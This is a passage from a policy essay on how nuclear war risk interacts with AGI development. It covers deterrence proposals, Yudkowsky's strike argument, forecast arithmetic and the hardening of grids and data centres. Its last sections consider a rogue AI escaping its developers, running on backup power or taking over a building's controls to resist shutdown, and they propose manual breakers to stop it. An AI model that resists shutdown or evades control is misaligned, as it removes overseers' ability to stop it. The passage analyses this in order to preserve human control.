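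Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, similarly proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Mazarr offers this as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects. He argues that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike rather than on a constant threat to launch one.

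Both proposals work best if AI progresses gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so the winner would not be determined on a single day. An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that an AI able to improve itself quickly could open a gap that no amount of resilience would close. It adds that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a confrontation.

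The first objection is serious, but it is partly offset by nuclear weapons, because a country that falls far behind in AI can still deter an invasion if its submarines survive. If AGI could disarm those submarines, hardened data centres would do little to protect the country. The Rideout strategy therefore relies on roughly the same conditions that Goldstein and Salib consider plausible but unproven.

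Resilience might also be worth building for its peacetime benefits alone. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's success with AI depends on the benefits it gains minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that gains 100 units of benefit from AI but loses 40 to such incidents ends up behind a slower country that gains 80 and loses 10. The paper is mainly about AI accidents rather than war, but some measures, such as training people to work when their computers fail, would help with both.

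### Yudkowsky on risking a nuclear exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, takes a very different view of how much nuclear risk is acceptable. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an international agreement to stop large AI training runs and wrote that allied nuclear countries should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to enforce it. Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

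Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant strikes with conventional weapons. If a country outside the agreement were building a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, he thinks the allies should be ready to destroy it, even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He accepted the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and sees no reason to use one on a data centre.

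He also wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance. He thought both world wars began partly because governments had not made clear what they would fight over. A country that expected the allies to back down might build the data centre, and the allies might then bomb it anyway. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent, but admitted that enforcing a treaty against a country that never signed it would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

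A contributor to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* criticised Yudkowsky's proposal for leaving out most of what governments would need to carry it out. It did not describe a series of milder steps before an air strike, or explain how countries would reach an agreement and track chips. The critic also asked what would happen as dangerous AI came to need less compute, how confident anyone could be of detecting a violation, and what benefits of AI people would give up.

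These gaps affect whether the risk is worth taking. Let *p* be the chance that the training run would kill everyone, *w* the chance that bombing the data centre leads to nuclear war, and *d* the share of humanity that the war would kill. If the strike removes a fraction *e* of the danger from the run, it lowers expected deaths only if

*wd* < *ep*

Suppose that *w* is 20 percent and the war would kill half of humanity, so that *wd* is 10 percent. A strike that ended the danger completely would be worth the risk if the run had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If the country rebuilt in a better-protected place, and the strike removed only a quarter of the danger, that chance would have to be above 40 percent. Yudkowsky thinks it is far higher, so his conclusion follows from his estimate. A government that puts the chance at a few percent should not take the same risk.

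If the other government believed the threat, it might cancel the training run, and the allies would not need to strike. But a government that did not share the allies' fear of AI would see only foreign aircraft approaching its territory, and might expect further attacks. Clear warnings would make a misunderstanding less likely, but the governments would still disagree about the danger from AI.

### How war enters forecasts of AGI

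Many forecasts of AGI extend the recent growth in chips, spending and algorithms. They assume, often without saying so, that nobody will bomb the factories. If the risk of war is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

Adding such a risk to a forecast usually moves the average date of AGI more than the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose that without a war AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years, so the average and the median are both ten years away. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that postpones AGI by thirty years if it comes before AGI. The war has about a 9.4 percent chance of happening first, so the average date moves by 9.4 percent of thirty years, or 2.8 years, while the median moves by about six months.

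The difference arises because the average depends on how late the delayed cases are, while the median depends only on how many fall after it. Once a delay is long enough to push a case past the median, making it longer raises the average but doesn't change the median.

| Delay if the war comes first | Average date moves by | Median date moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
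| 30 years | 2.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 years | 9.4 years | 0.5 years |
| AGI never arrives | No finite average | 0.5 years |

People who work on AI safety should care most about the chance that AGI arrives early, which the risk of war hardly changes. In the same example, the chance of AGI within five years falls only from 25 percent to 24.4 percent. The effect on the average arrival date may also be overstated, because few wars would delay AI by thirty years. The forecasts described earlier imply roughly a 3 percent chance of a very large nuclear war before 2050, or a little over 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a thirty-year delay would move the average by about four months.

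Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give war a much larger role. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. They list ten conditions for this, estimate the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiply these estimates to get 0.4 percent.

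One condition is that war does not derail the work. They estimate a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond that year, so the chance of derailment is 30 percent. Most of the risk comes from Taiwan, where skilled forecasters had put the chance of a conflict at 14 percent over five years. That becomes 36 percent over fifteen years if the yearly risk stays the same. Like Cotton-Barratt, they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely, because a country about to lose its exports and its military standing might attack.

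A critic thought they relied too heavily on TSMC, since Samsung was perhaps one generation of technology behind and Intel two. They replied that losing TSMC would delay AGI by several years rather than make it impossible. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to another company's factories, which would have little spare capacity. Another critic noticed a tension between the conditions, because the paper's discussion of war follows an assumption that chip production has already expanded enormously. If much of that expansion were outside Taiwan, an invasion would do less damage than the 30 percent estimate implies.

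Removing all risk of war would raise the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. The factor that lowers it most is the 16 percent chance that running AGI becomes cheap enough. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so readers may well reject some of the technical estimates, and the war estimate would then need to change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower the risk of derailment substantially. If the 40 percent chance of war were spread evenly over the period, it would be about 13 percent for the first five years, and the chance of derailment would be about 9 percent instead of 30.

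### Hardening grids and data centres

Protection against an electromagnetic pulse is the most technical of the measures that would help against both war and AI. The US military's standard for fixed ground sites, MIL-STD-188-125, calls for the roughly 80 dB of shielding and the cable protection described earlier. Owners have to keep testing the shield, because door seals wear out and workers drill holes for new wires. The IEC publishes standards for civilian equipment, but companies can ignore them unless a law or contract requires them.

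American policy has relied mainly on studies and persuasion. In March 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify the systems most at risk from EMP and to test ways of protecting them, but it did not make companies pay for protection. At the time, mandatory standards required utilities to study their exposure to solar storms but not to nuclear pulses. For data centres, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide from November, lists federal reviews of foreign investment, a data security programme and export controls among the requirements that developers should plan for. All three address foreign influence, spying or the loss of technology rather than EMP.

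Cost is a large part of the problem. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports a bunker seller's estimate that a new underground data centre hardened against nuclear attack would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. He estimates that an average-sized one would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers, and would take more than three years to build. A bunker protects mainly against blast, so the data centre would also need shielding against an electromagnetic pulse.

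A rough calculation shows why a company might not pay for a bunker to protect its equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. Suppose a site contains $10 billion of equipment with a useful life of five years, the chance of a damaging pulse is 0.1 percent a year, and the pulse would destroy half of the equipment. The expected loss over five years is about $25 million, while the bunker would add roughly $100 million to the cost of the building. The company would therefore probably choose cheaper steps, such as surge protectors and spare cooling controllers in metal boxes. A government might still pay to harden a few sites if hospitals, banks or power companies could not work without them.

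Recent attacks have made companies think harder about physical protection in general. According to CNews' *Война на Ближнем Востоке заставляет Microsoft создавать бронированные дата-центры* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2026 that such attacks would change how companies design data centres, and that the changes would differ by region. He also called for international rules to protect data centres as civilian infrastructure. Those rules would be hard to apply to sites that also serve armed forces, and Iranian state media justified the attacks in the Gulf by saying that the targets did so.

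Spare capacity abroad can protect a service better than thick walls. On 23 September 2026, a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one in twenty of its clients were affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* contrasts this with the Russian company Yandex, which suffered interruptions and damage to its AI infrastructure when Ukrainian drones hit three of its sites in October. Reserving capacity abroad suits websites and records but is much less practical for training a large AI model, since few companies could afford to keep a second set of accelerators idle in another country.

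Money spent on the grid helps far more people. A capacitor in a transformer's connection to earth blocks the nearly direct current that E3 produces, while letting ordinary alternating current through. Utilities can also store spare relays and agree to share spare transformers. These measures also protect against solar storms, so they are easier to justify to someone who thinks a nuclear attack is very unlikely. A researcher who drafted a list of possible nuclear studies in 2021 guessed that pulse attacks had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing or strongly contributing to an existential catastrophe, but thought a few weeks' work could greatly improve the guess.

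### Food, safety research and crisis channels

Plans for feeding people would save lives after a large nuclear war, whatever happened to AI. Governments could decide in advance how to move grain from livestock to people, which cold-tolerant crops to plant, and how exporters and importers would keep trading. Food importers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would gain most. Such plans might also make later AI development safer, since governments short of food and at odds with their neighbours are unlikely to inspect each other's AI laboratories.

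Funders could help AI safety research survive a war by supporting teams in countries that are less likely to be targets. Each team would have its own copies of published models and a few racks of servers to run them on. This would cost far less than a large data centre. It would benefit whoever built advanced AI after the war, possibly in a country that has no large AI company today.

Every extra copy of the most capable private models gives thieves another chance to steal them. Experts at a July 2025 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists warned that security at the leading AI companies lagged behind the value of their model weights, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Teams abroad could start with open models, which don't carry this risk.

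Crisis channels between governments are cheap and would help with both dangers. The same publication suggests talking with competitors about the most destabilising events, including loss of control over AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and making detailed plans for AI-related cyber crises. A government that suddenly lost part of its power grid might suspect a rival when the real cause was an AI that had escaped its developers. A direct line between officials who already knew each other would let the rival explain this and offer evidence. The line should be among the first systems hardened against electromagnetic pulses, since the two governments might need it most just after one.

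| Measure | Who gains most | Likely effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the grid | Everyone connected to it, also after solar storms | Small |
| Hardening AI data centres | Their owners, and governments that depend on them | May make a dangerous AI harder to stop |
| Food planning | Poor people and food-importing countries | May keep governments stable enough to cooperate |
| Safety research in several countries | Whoever builds AI after a war | Lower, if the research continues |
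| Crisis channels | Nuclear powers and their neighbours | Lower, if officials use them early |

### Hardened data centres are harder to switch off

A data centre that could keep running after a nuclear attack could also withstand its own government's attempts to shut it down. Shielding, guards, private power and large fuel stocks would help in both cases. Even ordinary data centres have backup power. After a line fault in Virginia in July 2026, so many switched to it that demand on the grid fell by more than 3 GW almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). If an official cut off grid power to a rogue AI, demand might fall in the same way while the AI kept running on backup power.

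The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* calls continuity of compute a national security priority because government agencies increasingly use AI to carry out tasks and make decisions. As agencies come to depend more on AI, the case for hardening data centres grows stronger, but a deliberate shutdown would also cause more harm.

Rival governments face a similar dilemma. If each side's AI projects could survive an attack, neither would gain much by striking first, which is the outcome Mazarr hopes for. But a government would then lose its last means of stopping a rival's AI that it feared. Hiding and dispersing chips would also make it much harder to verify a treaty that limited AI, because inspectors would have to find the chips before they could count them.

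An illustrative calculation suggests that hardening a site against electromagnetic pulses could benefit its owner but leave society worse off. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will urgently need to shut down a dangerous AI there during the site's lifetime, and that hardening lowers the chance that the shutdown succeeds from 90 to 70 percent. Hardening then adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that a dangerous AI stays in operation. In return, it protects against perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of a damaging pulse. The pulse would cost the owner a great deal of money and delay some research, but a dangerous AI that nobody could stop might be far worse.

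Governments can avoid much of the conflict by choosing carefully what to harden. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about losing control of AI, in which participants gave priority to more resilient infrastructure and a response plan made before the crisis. If hospitals, waterworks and telephones could run without the large AI data centres, officials could shut those data centres down sooner and with less harm. This independence would also help people after a nuclear attack.

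A data center could also put its storage, cooling controls and safety systems on protected backup power, and leave the accelerators on a separate circuit that loses power when the grid fails. The equipment would then have a good chance of surviving a blackout, but no large model could run during it. The accelerators' circuit should also have breakers that staff can open by hand, because an AI that had taken over the building's control system could ignore an electronic command. The owner would lose some computing time in every ordinary power cut, so few companies are likely to build this way unless a regulator or a large customer insists.
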